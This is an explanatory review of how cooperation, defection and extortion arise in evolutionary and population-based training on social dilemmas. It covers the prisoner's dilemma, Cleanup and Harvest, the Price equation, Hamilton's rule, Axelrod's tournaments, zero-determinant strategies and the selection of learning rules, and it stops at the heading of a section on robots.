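# Population-based and evolutionary training in social dilemmas: when cooperation emerges and when exploiters win

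## Social dilemmas, population training and the levels of selection

A social dilemma is a situation in which each individual does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all act that way. Shared fisheries, grazing land and irrigation systems are common examples. In a fishery, a boat that casts another net keeps the extra catch, while the whole fleet bears the loss of fish. Biologists and economists have long studied how people and animals overcome such dilemmas. Computer scientists also run experiments in which a population of programs, robots or neural networks plays a social dilemma. They copy the members that score well, with small random changes, and observe how the population changes over generations.

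Sometimes cooperators, who give up some of their own reward so that others gain, take over the population and stay. Often defectors (free-riders), who take the benefit without contributing, do so instead. An exploiter is any agent that gains at the expense of cooperators, for example by free-riding on them, deceiving them or extorting them. Some populations end in reward gaming, where the measured score rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. Which outcome occurs depends heavily on how the experimenter arranges the copying.

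### The dilemma in one table

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard simple model of a social dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives these payoffs, with the row player's listed first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
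|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But if both defect, each gets 1, whereas each would get 3 if both cooperated. Leibo and colleagues label the payoffs R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. A two-player game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of greed (T > R) and fear (P > S) is present. The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear.

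Suppose a large population plays this game in random pairs, and a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. The replicator equation describes this process, and Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) use it as the basic description of well-mixed populations in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 3x + 1. Because defectors always earn 1 more, the cooperators' share changes at the rate −x(1 − x), which is negative whenever both strategies are present. As cooperation declines, the average payoff falls from 3 towards 1. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, makes the general point that selection in a mixed population keeps lowering average fitness (the score that determines who leaves copies) unless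 another mechanism supports cooperation.

### Dilemmas played out over time

In a fishery, defecting means overfishing, which happens over a season and comes in degrees. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined the sequential social dilemma, in which cooperating or defecting is a course of behaviour over many steps in a simulated world rather than a single move. It consists of a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. In a Markov game, the world changes with the players' joint actions, and each player receives rewards along the way. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it sees. To check that a game qualifies, the researchers match policies from the two sets against each other and test whether the long-run payoffs satisfy the inequalities above.

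Researchers partly decide where to draw the line between the sets. Leibo and colleagues treated aggression as defection in Gathering, a game in which two players collect apples and can knock each other out of play with a beam. The extra detail of such games also changes the predictions. Gathering and Wolfpack, a hunting game, both reduce to prisoner's dilemmas when their payoffs are tabulated, yet the same factor promoted cooperation in one and discouraged it in the other.

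Payoff tables become unwieldy with more than two players. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) plot one player's payoffs for cooperating and for defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. In a social dilemma, universal cooperation must pay each player more than universal defection and more than being exploited. Defecting must also pay more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. Later experiments reuse two of their games, Cleanup and Harvest. In each, five agents share a grid for 1,000 steps, see only a 15-by-15 window around themselves and earn 1 for every apple they eat.

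In Cleanup, apples grow in a field at a rate that depends on how clean a distant river is. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 on each step until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and at 40% they stop growing. Every episode starts at that level, so no apples grow until someone leaves the field to clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and the apples go to whoever is in the field. This makes Cleanup a public goods dilemma, in which individuals must give up reward to provide something that everyone shares.

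In Harvest, cooperation requires restraint rather than work. An apple can regrow only if others remain within two squares. The chance per step is 5% with three or more nearby apples, 2% with two, and 0.5% with one. If none remain, the apple can't regrow for the rest of the episode. An agent that strips a patch gets all its apples at once but stops the patch from regrowing for everyone, which makes this a commons dilemma. In both games, an agent can also fine another with a beam, losing 1 reward itself while the target loses 50, so a group could learn to police its free-riders.

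Harvest derives from the commons game in Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, where a hit removed the target for 25 steps instead of fining it. The agents were independent, self-interested learners. For about 900 episodes they wandered around and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at picking, and the stock ran out roughly halfway through each episode. At the low point, agents collected less than half of what they had collected when acting at random. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered because the agents had learned to shoot each other out of the game, and with fewer pickers active at any moment, the apples had time to grow back.

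The total harvest alone would not have shown that. Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures. Efficiency is the group's total reward per time step. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' earnings, so it equals 1 when all agents earn the same and falls as earnings become more unequal. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards, so a group that strips the map early scores low. Peace is the number of agents not temporarily out of play after being hit.

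Each of these metrics is misleading on its own. If three of five agents in Cleanup eat 100 apples each while the other two clean and eat none, efficiency may be high, but equality is 0.6. A group that picks only a few apples, all near the end of the episode, has high sustainability.

### Population-based training

Reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error from rewards, changes an agent within its own lifetime. Population-based training (PBT) puts a slower loop around it, in which agents replace one another. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, designed it to tune hyperparameters, the settings of the learning process itself, such as how large a correction the network makes after each batch of experience. It runs like this:

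1. Many networks train in parallel, each with its own weights and its own settings.
2. At intervals the procedure gives each network a score.
3. Once a network has trained long enough since its last change, the procedure compares its score with the others'. A network that lags behind loses its weights and settings and receives a copy of a better network's.
4. The copied settings mutate, for instance by a random factor of 0.8 or 1.2, and training resumes.

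Inheritance of this kind is unlike that of animals, since the copy starts with everything its parent has learned.

Population-based training is useful for social dilemmas because the score that decides what gets copied can differ from the quantity that learning improves. Jaderberg and colleagues require only that the two correlate. For example, they trained translation networks by gradient descent but selected them on BLEU, a common measure of translation quality. Similarly, an experimenter can let each agent learn from the apples it collects, but copy parts of agents according to how many apples the group collects. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to evolve small networks that compute an extra reward inside each agent.

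The method is still spreading. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) used it to train eight copies of a language model on reasoning and tool use. The population did better on all four benchmarks than eight independent runs with the same computing budget. Because replacing members too often makes a population uniform, they limited the copying by replacing a model only if it trailed the best by a set margin.

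PBT tends to favor whichever network is currently ahead. Jaderberg and colleagues called it greedy from the start, and *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) treats this as a key weakness that earlier improvements did not address. The weakness could be worse in a social dilemma, because a defector among cooperators gets ahead immediately and the damage it does appears later.

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) models weights as changing quickly under noisy gradient descent and settings as changing slowly under selection and mutation. If the two speeds are far enough apart, each setting has an effective fitness, which is its average score once learning has settled down, and the population of settings follows an equation similar to the replicator equation, with mutation added. Borghi and colleagues also prove that with strong enough selection,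 the population's average moves toward the fittest setting, provided there is a single best one. That guarantee does not carry over to Cleanup, because the model assumes that a network's fitness depends on that network alone, and in Cleanup it also depends on the other players.

Fast learning can also lead to defection. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, point out that reinforcement learning works on a single agent and selection on the strategies of a whole population, but that replicator equations can describe both. They analysed learners in a one-shot donation game, where a player can give up some payoff to give the other a larger benefit. Mutual defection was the only outcome in which each player's choice was the best reply to the other's. (Agents that explore too little can get stuck cooperating because of wrong estimates.) So neither fast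 learning nor slow selection brings cooperation by itself, at least in a one-shot game among strangers. Selection does give an experimenter a second place to apply a score, in addition to the reward each agent learns from.

### Two groups of ten

A small example with two groups of ten agents shows how much the choice of score matters. One group has eight cooperators and the other has two. An agent's fitness is the number of copies it leaves, and every agent has a baseline fitness of 10. Each cooperator lowers its own fitness by 1 and adds 0.5 to the fitness of every member of its group, including itself.

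| | Group with 8 cooperators | Group with 2 cooperators | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness of a cooperator | 13 | 10 | 12.4 (average) |
| Fitness of a defector | 14 | 11 | 11.6 (average) |
| Cooperators before copying | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Cooperators after copying | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

Within each group, defectors score one point more than cooperators, so the cooperators' share falls. Across all twenty agents, the cooperators' share rises because most of them are in the more successful group, which produces 132 copies while the other produces 108.

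If each group instead has five cooperators, each cooperator has a fitness of 11.5 and each defector 12.5, and the cooperators' share drops from 50% to 47.9%. Only the grouping has changed; the agents, cost and benefit are the same. A split of seven and three is still too even, and their share falls to 49.6%. Cooperators need assortment, a tendency to meet other cooperators more often than they would by chance, and they need it repeatedly. If the original two groups stayed isolated, the cooperators' share would keep falling in both until the early gain was gone.

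In all these cases selection is at the individual level, meaning that each agent leaves copies according to its own score. The experimenter can instead impose group-level selection and copy agents according to their group's score. Every member of the more cooperative group then leaves 13.2 copies and every member of the other leaves 10.8. Cooperators are no longer penalized, because they leave as many copies as the defectors in their group, and the share of cooperators rises to 53%. If each group has five cooperators, however, the same rule leaves that share unchanged because the groups score the same.

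### The Price equation and Hamilton's rule

George Price's equation does the bookkeeping. In the simple form that *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule* gives, which leaves out mutation, it reads

Δp = Cov(w, p) / w̄

Here p stands for how much of the trait an individual carries (1 for a cooperator, 0 for a defector), w is its fitness, w̄ is the average fitness, and Δp is the change in the trait's share of the population. A trait spreads if its bearers are fitter than average. For a population in groups of equal size, the covariance splits in two:

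Δp = (covariance between groups + average covariance within groups) / w̄

In the example, each group's average fitness differs from the overall mean of 12 by 1.2, and its share of cooperators differs from the overall 50% by 0.3. The between-group part is therefore 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. Inside each group, a cooperator's fitness is 1 lower than a defector's and the variance of the trait is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the within-group part is −0.16. The two parts sum to 0.20, and dividing by the mean fitness of 12 gives the rise of 1.7 percentage points. With five cooperators in each group, the between-group part is zero and the within-group part is −0.25.

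The same total can be calculated from the individual's side. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) states the rule, proposed by the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1964, that selection favours a cooperative behaviour if br > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c the cost to the actor and r their relatedness. Relatedness within groups measures how much more alike members are in their inherited parts than agents drawn at random, from 0 for random mixing to 1 for clones. In the example, it is the between-group share of the trait's total variance, 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. A cooperator hands out 0.5 ten times, so b is 5, and c is 1. Cooperation spreads because 5 × 0.36 = 1.8, which is more than 1. It breaks even at a relatedness of 0.2, so it does not spread with the seven-three split, where relatedness is 0.16.

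Either account can be converted into the other by rearranging terms. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* rewrites Hamilton's rule as the sum of a between-group term, (b − c)R, and a within-group term, −c(1 − R), where R is relatedness. Substituting the numbers and multiplying by the total variance of 0.25 gives 0.36 between groups and −0.16 within them, as before.

According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, relatedness in the most general form of Hamilton's rule includes likeness that does not come from kinship, such as likeness produced by "greenbeard" mechanisms, in which bearers of a trait recognise and favour one another. Agents that run copies of the same network also count as related, as do the robots on which experimenters have tested the rule.

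### One process or two?

Biologists have argued for decades over whether group selection and kin selection (which Hamilton's rule describes) are rival causes of cooperation or two ways of accounting for the same change. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, most biologists consider them formally equivalent, though a growing number disagree. Cooperation needs assortment on either account. *Price's equation made clear* argues most firmly for equivalence, saying that both views follow from the same mathematics, so they cannot be competing hypotheses and the long debate largely lacked substance.

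However, two calculations can give the same total without describing the same causes. *Beyond formal equivalence* objects that a split into between-group and within-group parts does not by itself reveal the level at which selection acts, because selection on individuals can also make groups differ. If the trait in the example instead adds 1 to its bearer's own fitness and does nothing for anyone else, the group with eight bearers averages 10.8 and the group with two averages 10.2. The equation then gives a between-group part of 0.09, even though group membership does not affect anyone's fitness.

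The objection is a good one, but it is a bigger problem for people who study wild animals than for people who build artificial populations, because the builders wrote the copying rule. If the program copies by group total, selection acts on groups by construction. If it copies by individual score, a positive between-group part reflects which individuals were grouped together.

Researchers also disagree about how widely Hamilton's rule applies. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) argues that every possible model of how fitness depends on behaviour has its own Price-like equation, which gives a nested family of rules rather than a single one. The two groups of ten are a simple case because each cooperator adds the same 0.5 however many others cooperate. In Cleanup, a first cleaner who barely reduces the pollution in a saturated river makes hardly any apples grow.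 The benefit of one more cleaner depends on how many are already at work, so no single b and c can describe it.

In a simple model of group selection that Nowak describes, individuals reproduce inside their group. A group that reaches a certain size may split in two, and another group then dies out to keep the number of groups constant. Groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often, but defectors reproduce faster than cooperators inside every mixed group.

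*Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026) studies a setting less favourable to cooperation. In the model, 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals sit on a ring. Individuals play a prisoner's dilemma within their group, choosing any degree of cooperation from 0 to 1. Each group also plays the same game against its two neighbours, with its members' average cooperation as its move. Defecting gives the higher payoff at both levels, and cooperation would vanish if groups met at random.

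Cooperation survived at an intermediate level when a group that split replaced its worst-scoring neighbour, or when the best-scoring neighbour replaced a group that died. When a successful group replaced a random neighbour, cooperation disappeared even with selection inside the groups switched off, probably because the best-scoring groups sit among other cooperative groups and their offspring mostly displace cooperators. Splitting groups more unevenly, so that the daughter groups differed more, raised cooperation, as one would expect from the between-group part of Price's equation. The effect of group selection on cooperation therefore depends heavily on which group replaces which.

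### What to ask of each case

The same questions apply to a robot colony and to a population of language models. One is what passes from generation to generation, which may be a whole network with all it has learned, a few settings, the part that computes an agent's rewards, or a piece of text. Another is whose score counts, which determines whether cooperators face the within-group penalty at all. Hughes and colleagues warn that learning directly from a group score can produce lazy agents and reward agents who did nothing to earn it, a problem that grows with group size.

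Who meets whom also matters, and in the two groups of ten it made the difference between 51.7% and 47.9%. The last factor is what an agent can game. Selection raises whatever the score measures, whether or not the experimenter intended it. Xu and colleagues guard against this by selecting their models on one set of tasks and reporting results on a held-out set. A population whose members meet only each other has no held-out test.

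## Strategies and learning rules evolved in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Defection wins when strangers play the prisoner's dilemma once. If the same two players meet for many rounds, each can base its next move on the other's last one, so a defection that gains a point now may lose several later. Biologists call cooperation sustained this way direct reciprocity. In the experiments below, each strategy leaves copies according to its own payoff, with no scoring of groups or sorting of players by kinship, so if cooperation spreads, reciprocity must be the cause.

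### Axelrod's genetic algorithm

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner among 14 entries was the simplest, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats whatever the other player did last. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries. (The record has gaps. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note that only a report survives from the first tournament, and that the final code of the second is missing.)

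*The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1987) used a genetic algorithm to evolve strategies instead of having people write them. A genetic algorithm is a search method that copies, recombines and mutates strings of symbols. Each strategy's move depended on the previous three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and a string of 64 letters, each C (cooperate) or D (defect), gives the move for every history. Six more letters supply an imaginary history for the opening rounds, so each strategy is a string of 70 letters, and there are about 10²¹ possible strategies.

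Each generation had 20 strategies, and each strategy played 151 rounds against each of eight fixed opponents. Axelrod took these opponents from the second tournament because a program's scores against them explained 98% of the variance in tournament results. Fitness was a weighted average of the eight scores. A strategy with an average score got one mating, a strategy one standard deviation above average got two, and a strategy one standard deviation below average got none. Each mating produced two offspring by cutting the parents' strings, usually in one place, and swapping the pieces. Mutation then flipped about one letter for every two strings. Axelrod ran this process 40 times, for 50 generations each time, starting from random strings.

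The payoffs were 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Most runs produced something close to tit-for-tat. The evolved strategies made the same choice as tit-for-tat 95% of the time. They kept up mutual cooperation, retaliated against an unprovoked defection, and went back to cooperating once the other player did.

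In 11 of the 40 runs, though, the typical strategy clearly outscored tit-for-tat, with a median of at least 450 points compared with 428. (Unbroken mutual cooperation for 151 rounds would give 453.) These strategies defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, then used the opponent's response to tell which opponent it was. They exploited the one opponent of the eight that could be exploited. With most of the others, they made up for the early defection and settled into cooperation, though they achieved somewhat less cooperation with two of them. No human entrant had done this. When Axelrod let each offspring inherit from only one parent, such populations appeared in 5 of 40 runs.

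The exploiters succeeded because the strategy they exploited could not die out. Axelrod pointed out that if the opponents' numbers had depended on their own scores, the exploited strategy would have become rarer and the exploiters' advantage would have shrunk. He doubted that the new strategies would do well elsewhere. The eight opponents represented a much larger field, and selection favored strategies that exploited a weakness in that small set, which is close to reward gaming.

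He then removed the fixed opponents and let the 20 strategies play each other, in ten runs. Cooperation collapsed at first, because random strategies hardly respond to the other player's moves and defection is the best policy against an unresponsive partner. After ten or twenty generations the trend reversed, because a few strategies had begun to reciprocate cooperation. They did very well with one another and lost little to defectors, so they multiplied, and average scores rose again.

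### Errors and the cycles of Nowak and Sigmund

Later researchers mostly limited players' memory to the previous round and allowed moves to be random. In a long game, such a player can be described by four probabilities, which give its chance of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The table lists the player's own last move first.

| Memory-one strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
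|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | g | 1 | g |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the other player defects, generous tit-for-tat still cooperates with probability g. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and changes it after a poor one (1 or 0). Every strategy in the table except the last is reactive, meaning its move depends only on what the other player did.

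Tit-for-tat does poorly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another error breaks the pattern. Over a long game with rare errors, the pair spends equal time in all four outcomes and averages 2.25 per round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover quickly from the same mistake. They both defect in the next round, get a low score, and switch back to cooperating.

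Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations of reactive strategies in which higher-scoring strategies spread. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) recount in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that most of these populations ended in unconditional defection. Occasionally tit-for-tat spread among the defectors and made it possible for generous tit-for-tat to spread in turn. Generous tit-for-tat resists defectors and scores higher than tit-for-tat when players make mistakes. Sigmund warned in *Discover* that generous cooperation was by no means the usual result. It also didn't last when Lorens Imhof and Nowak added a steady supply of mutants. In a generous population, unconditional cooperators do as well as everyone else, so they can accumulate until defectors exploit them, and the population keeps cycling between cooperation and defection.

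In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund extended the simulations to a wider range of probabilistic strategies, and win-stay, lose-shift did unexpectedly well. It corrects errors and also keeps out unconditional cooperators, the easily exploited players whose slow build-up ruins generous populations. After one accidental defection against such a player, it earns 5, which counts as a win, so it keeps defecting.

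Win-stay, lose-shift is weak against a steady defector because it cooperates every second round. In the donation game, a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b. A defector among win-stay, lose-shift players therefore averages b/2 per round, while those players earn b − c with each other, so they resist defectors only if b is more than twice c. They also have trouble spreading in a population of defectors, and need another strategy to reduce the number of defectors first.

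### Extortion in a single match

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that some memory-one strategies can force an unfair division on the other player, which had long seemed impossible for a simple strategy. These are called "zero-determinant strategies" because the proof uses determinants. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, gave a more elementary argument.

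Over a long game, a player's chance of cooperating cannot keep rising or falling, so its average change from one round to the next must be zero. If the player has just cooperated, the change is p − 1, where p is the chance of cooperating again. If it has just defected, the change is simply p. Writing v for the share of rounds that end in each outcome,

v(CC)[p(CC) − 1] + v(CD)[p(CD) − 1] + v(DC)p(DC) + v(DD)p(DD) = 0

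and this holds whatever the partner does. The player is free to choose the four numbers that multiply the v's. Suppose it makes each of them proportional to

(own payoff − 1) − χ(partner's payoff − 1)

for the outcome in question, where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection. The sum then becomes a relation between the two players' average scores, x for the extortioner and y for the partner:

x − 1 = χ(y − 1)

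The extortioner's surplus over mutual defection is always χ times the partner's. With χ = 3, the extortioner's surplus minus three times the partner's is −4 after CC, −13 after CD, 7 after DC and 0 after DD. These values are divided by 26 to keep the strategy's probabilities between 0 and 1, and then 1 is added to the first two. The extortioner therefore cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD.

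A partner that always defects against this strategy soon gets nothing but mutual defection, and both players average 1. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The partner then averages 1.91, which is the best it can do, and the extortioner averages 3.73. Compared with mutual defection, the partner gains 0.91 and the extortioner gains 2.73. Press and Dyson also simulated a partner that made small changes to its strategy whenever they raised its own score, playing against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In every case it ended up at the extortioner's ideal outcome, with 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for itself. A longer memory does not help the partner. Refusing to cooperate might help if the extortioner is paying attention and can be persuaded to ask for less. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with an extortion factor of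 1.

The "evolutionary opponent" in the paper's title is a single player that improves its score while the extortioner keeps its strategy fixed. In an evolving population, the extortioner's descendants also have to play each other.

### Why extortion spreads poorly

When two extortioners with a factor of 3 play each other, each one's surplus must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each earns 1, the same as two defectors.

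In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) analyzed a related zero-determinant strategy, which fixes its opponent's score at 2 whatever the opponent does. These are the average payoffs to the player named on the left.

| | Against the coercive strategy | Against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Coercive strategy** | 2 | 2.455 |
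| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 2 | 3 |

The coercive strategy beats win-stay, lose-shift in every match between them, 2.455 to 2. But both strategies earn 2 against a coercive player, and the coercive strategy earns less than win-stay, lose-shift does against a win-stay, lose-shift player. The coercive strategy therefore dies out under the replicator equation from any starting share, and it also died out in simulations with 1,024 individual agents. In the one exception Adami and Hintze found, coercive players recognise each other and cooperate among themselves, which can make them stable, although they would have to keep ahead of opponents who evolve to fake or evade the recognition.

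In very small populations, outscoring one's opponent matters more than earning a high payoff. With only two players, the winner of the match is also the fittest member of the population. Hilbe and colleagues give the condition under which win-stay, lose-shift always outscores extortioners in the donation game, and the case of a lone player shows where it comes from. In a population of M, one win-stay, lose-shift player among extortioners earns some surplus w from each partner. Each extortioner earns χw from that player and nothing from the others, an average of χw/(M − 1) per partner. The lone player is ahead if M is greater than 1 + χ, so with an extortion factor of χ = 3, a population of five is enough.

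When Hilbe and colleagues let mutants take any memory-one strategy, selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten. In larger populations, extortioners still helped win-stay, lose-shift replace defection. They do exactly as well as defectors in a population of defectors, so they can drift in by chance, and win-stay, lose-shift can then displace them. Tit-for-tat can help in the same way. A population with only defectors and win-stay, lose-shift players can stay stuck in defection for a long time.

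Other zero-determinant strategies do much better. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who tie the two scores together at the payoff for mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. If the pair falls short of full cooperation, such a generous player takes the larger share of the loss. It never outscores its opponent, but two generous players earn the full cooperative payoff. In simulations, populations of 100 extortioners evolved into generous players. When all memory-one strategies were available, populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than expected by chance, again except when the populations were very small.

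Under weak selection in a population of N, a generous player can lose up to (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times as much as its opponent without giving any mutant an advantage. This limit is about 1.7 for ten players and approaches 2 for large populations. Stewart and Plotkin also constructed a strategy that displaces win-stay, lose-shift, which Hilbe and colleagues had found to be the main winner in large populations. However, populations in Stewart and Plotkin's simulations also spent far more time near win-stay, lose-shift than expected by chance, so the two papers disagree less than they first appear to.

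Extortion can succeed in a large population if extortioners never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the symbionts living inside them as two separate populations, in which hosts play only symbionts. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When symbionts evolved faster, they gained for a while, but in the long run the hosts became extortioners and took more than 90% of the surplus. Slow evolution helps the hosts because a host surrounded by cooperative symbionts would do even better by defecting, and a quickly evolving host population would start defecting and lose the symbionts' cooperation. Extortion also appears as a stage in the training of some neural agents.

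### Selection among learning rules

In the work described so far, selection acts on finished strategies. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021), players learn their strategies during their lifetimes, and selection acts on how they learn. Population-based training has the same two loops, with learning in the inner loop and selection in the outer one.

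McAvoy and colleagues paired selfish learners in a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Each learner started with a random memory-one strategy, tried a slightly altered version, and kept it if its own payoff rose. Of 100,000 pairs, about 6% ended in mutual cooperation and the great majority in mutual defection.

Under the rival rule, a learner mostly accepts changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart. Most pairs reached full cooperation when only one player used this rule, even if the other was selfish. Under mutual defection, payoffs are equal and low, so the learner occasionally tries cooperating. This lowers its own payoff, but it can then make its cooperation depend on the partner's, so that the selfish partner earns more by cooperating too. Both parts of the rule are necessary. Learners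 that considered only the total became unconditional cooperators and their partners defected, while learners that considered only equality got equal but low payoffs. Combining fairness with self-interest was hardly better than self-interest alone.

To see which learning rule evolution would favour, McAvoy and colleagues measured each rule's payoff against itself and against the other after a given number of learning steps, then put the results into the replicator equation. Fitness was the learner's own payoff, with no credit for fairness or for the partner's gains. The selfish rule won with fewer than about 20 steps. Between about 20 and 60 steps, the winner depended on how common each rule was at the start. Beyond about 60 steps, the fairness-minded rule took over, even from an initial share of one in a thousand. An experimenter who scores learners after too few steps will therefore select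 the selfish ones.

So selection for individual payoff can favour agents that do not try to maximise it, but this depends on the game. Where two selfish learners already reach the highest joint payoff, as in some games that reward taking turns, the fairness-minded rule has no selective advantage, even if the selfish pair divides that payoff unequally. The comparison also included only two learning rules, and a third might exploit the fairness-minded one.

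McAvoy and colleagues compared both rules with data from an experiment in which people played against a hidden computer program. People earned the most money by cooperating fully, whether the program was generous or extortionate. In both conditions, their cooperation rate started at about 31%. It rose to 85% against the generous program but stayed at 33% against the extortionate one. People often refuse to be extorted, unlike Press and Dyson's simulated partner.

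### Whole populations of learners

Selfish learners can also reach cooperation without selection or copying. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners with reactive strategies, each described by its reciprocity (the chance of cooperating after the other cooperates) and its forgiveness (the chance of cooperating after the other defects). At every step, each learner played all the others and shifted both probabilities in the direction that raised its own payoff fastest. The population ended in unconditional defection when all learners shifted at the same rate, but in generous tit-for-tat, with close to the best possible payoffs, when some were fast and others slow.

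This result depends on r, a partner's reciprocity minus its forgiveness. When a player cooperates more often, it loses c each time, and its partner responds with r times as many extra acts of cooperation, each worth b. Cooperating more therefore increases the player's payoff only if r is greater than c/b, which was one half in the main simulations. In a random population the average r is zero, so at first everyone becomes less cooperative and forgiveness disappears. Fast learners also lose most of their reciprocity. Slow learners who started with high reciprocity still have it when forgiveness runs out, and there are enough of them to make reciprocating worthwhile for the rest. Forgiveness then recovers until r falls to c/b, where players forgive half of all defections.

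Wolfe and Plotkin checked this by switching the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. Populations that had started with mixed rates still reached cooperation after all learners switched to the same low rate, and populations that had started with equal rates still ended in defection after switching to mixed rates. The outcome depended on the variety that survived the first phase. A selection step that replaced low scorers during that phase might well have removed the slow reciprocators, since they are the ones others exploit.

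Geng and colleagues let a population learn which reactive strategy to use, starting with equal weight on all of them. The population moved to unconditional defection, then tit-for-tat, then generous tit-for-tat, much like Nowak and Sigmund's evolving populations. It then cycled among generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does the opposite of tit-for-tat, but cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout. Geng and colleagues also studied pairs of learners with memory-one strategies, in a game where cooperating gives the partner b and takes c from the cooperator. They proved that win-stay, lose-shift is stable if learners weight the next round's payoff, relative to the present one's, by more than c/(b − c). Because this weight is below 1, b must be more than twice c, the same threshold as for evolving populations. Tit-for-tat is never stable in this sense, because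 the best reply to it is either to always cooperate or to always defect.

Strategies with longer memory may outperform memory-one strategies. Zheng and colleagues describe a strategy with a memory of two rounds that Su and co-workers discovered by reinforcement learning. It beats most known strategies in pairwise play, and in evolving populations it dominates and raises cooperation.

### Mutation, noise and population size

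The simulations by Hilbe and colleagues and by Stewart and Plotkin assume rare mutation, so each mutant either takes over or vanishes before the next appears. More frequent mutation can reverse a result. Adami and Hintze tested their coercive strategy against a forgiving one that cooperates 42% of the time even after mutual defection. The coercive strategy won narrowly without mutation, but with a mutation rate of 1% per gene, populations that began with only coercive players evolved into the forgiving type within about 500 generations. A strategy is coercive only if its four probabilities satisfy an exact relationship, so most mutants of a coercive player are no longer coercive.

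In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, a small random push at every learning step led even a population with equal learning rates to something like generous tit-for-tat, though it did not help an isolated pair. Wolfe and Plotkin also displaced random fractions of populations that were already cooperating, with 500 trials each for mixed and equal learning rates. Populations with mixed rates recovered every time, while those with equal rates never did.

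Larger populations mostly favour cooperation. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, average payoffs rose with population size as win-stay, lose-shift displaced strategies that only beat their opponents. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, a larger population makes the outcome more predictable, whether or not that outcome is cooperation. Under the same conditions, groups of ten learners sometimes cooperated and sometimes did not, while in groups of a thousand the benefit-to-cost ratio and the spread of learning rates almost entirely determined whether they cooperated.

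Selection on individual payoff can thus keep cooperation high among partners who meet repeatedly, if the population is larger than about ten and the benefit of cooperating is large enough relative to the cost. It is much worse at keeping any one strategy in place, and if a population drifts from reciprocity to unconditional cooperation, defectors can invade it again.

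## Robots bred under individual and colony selection

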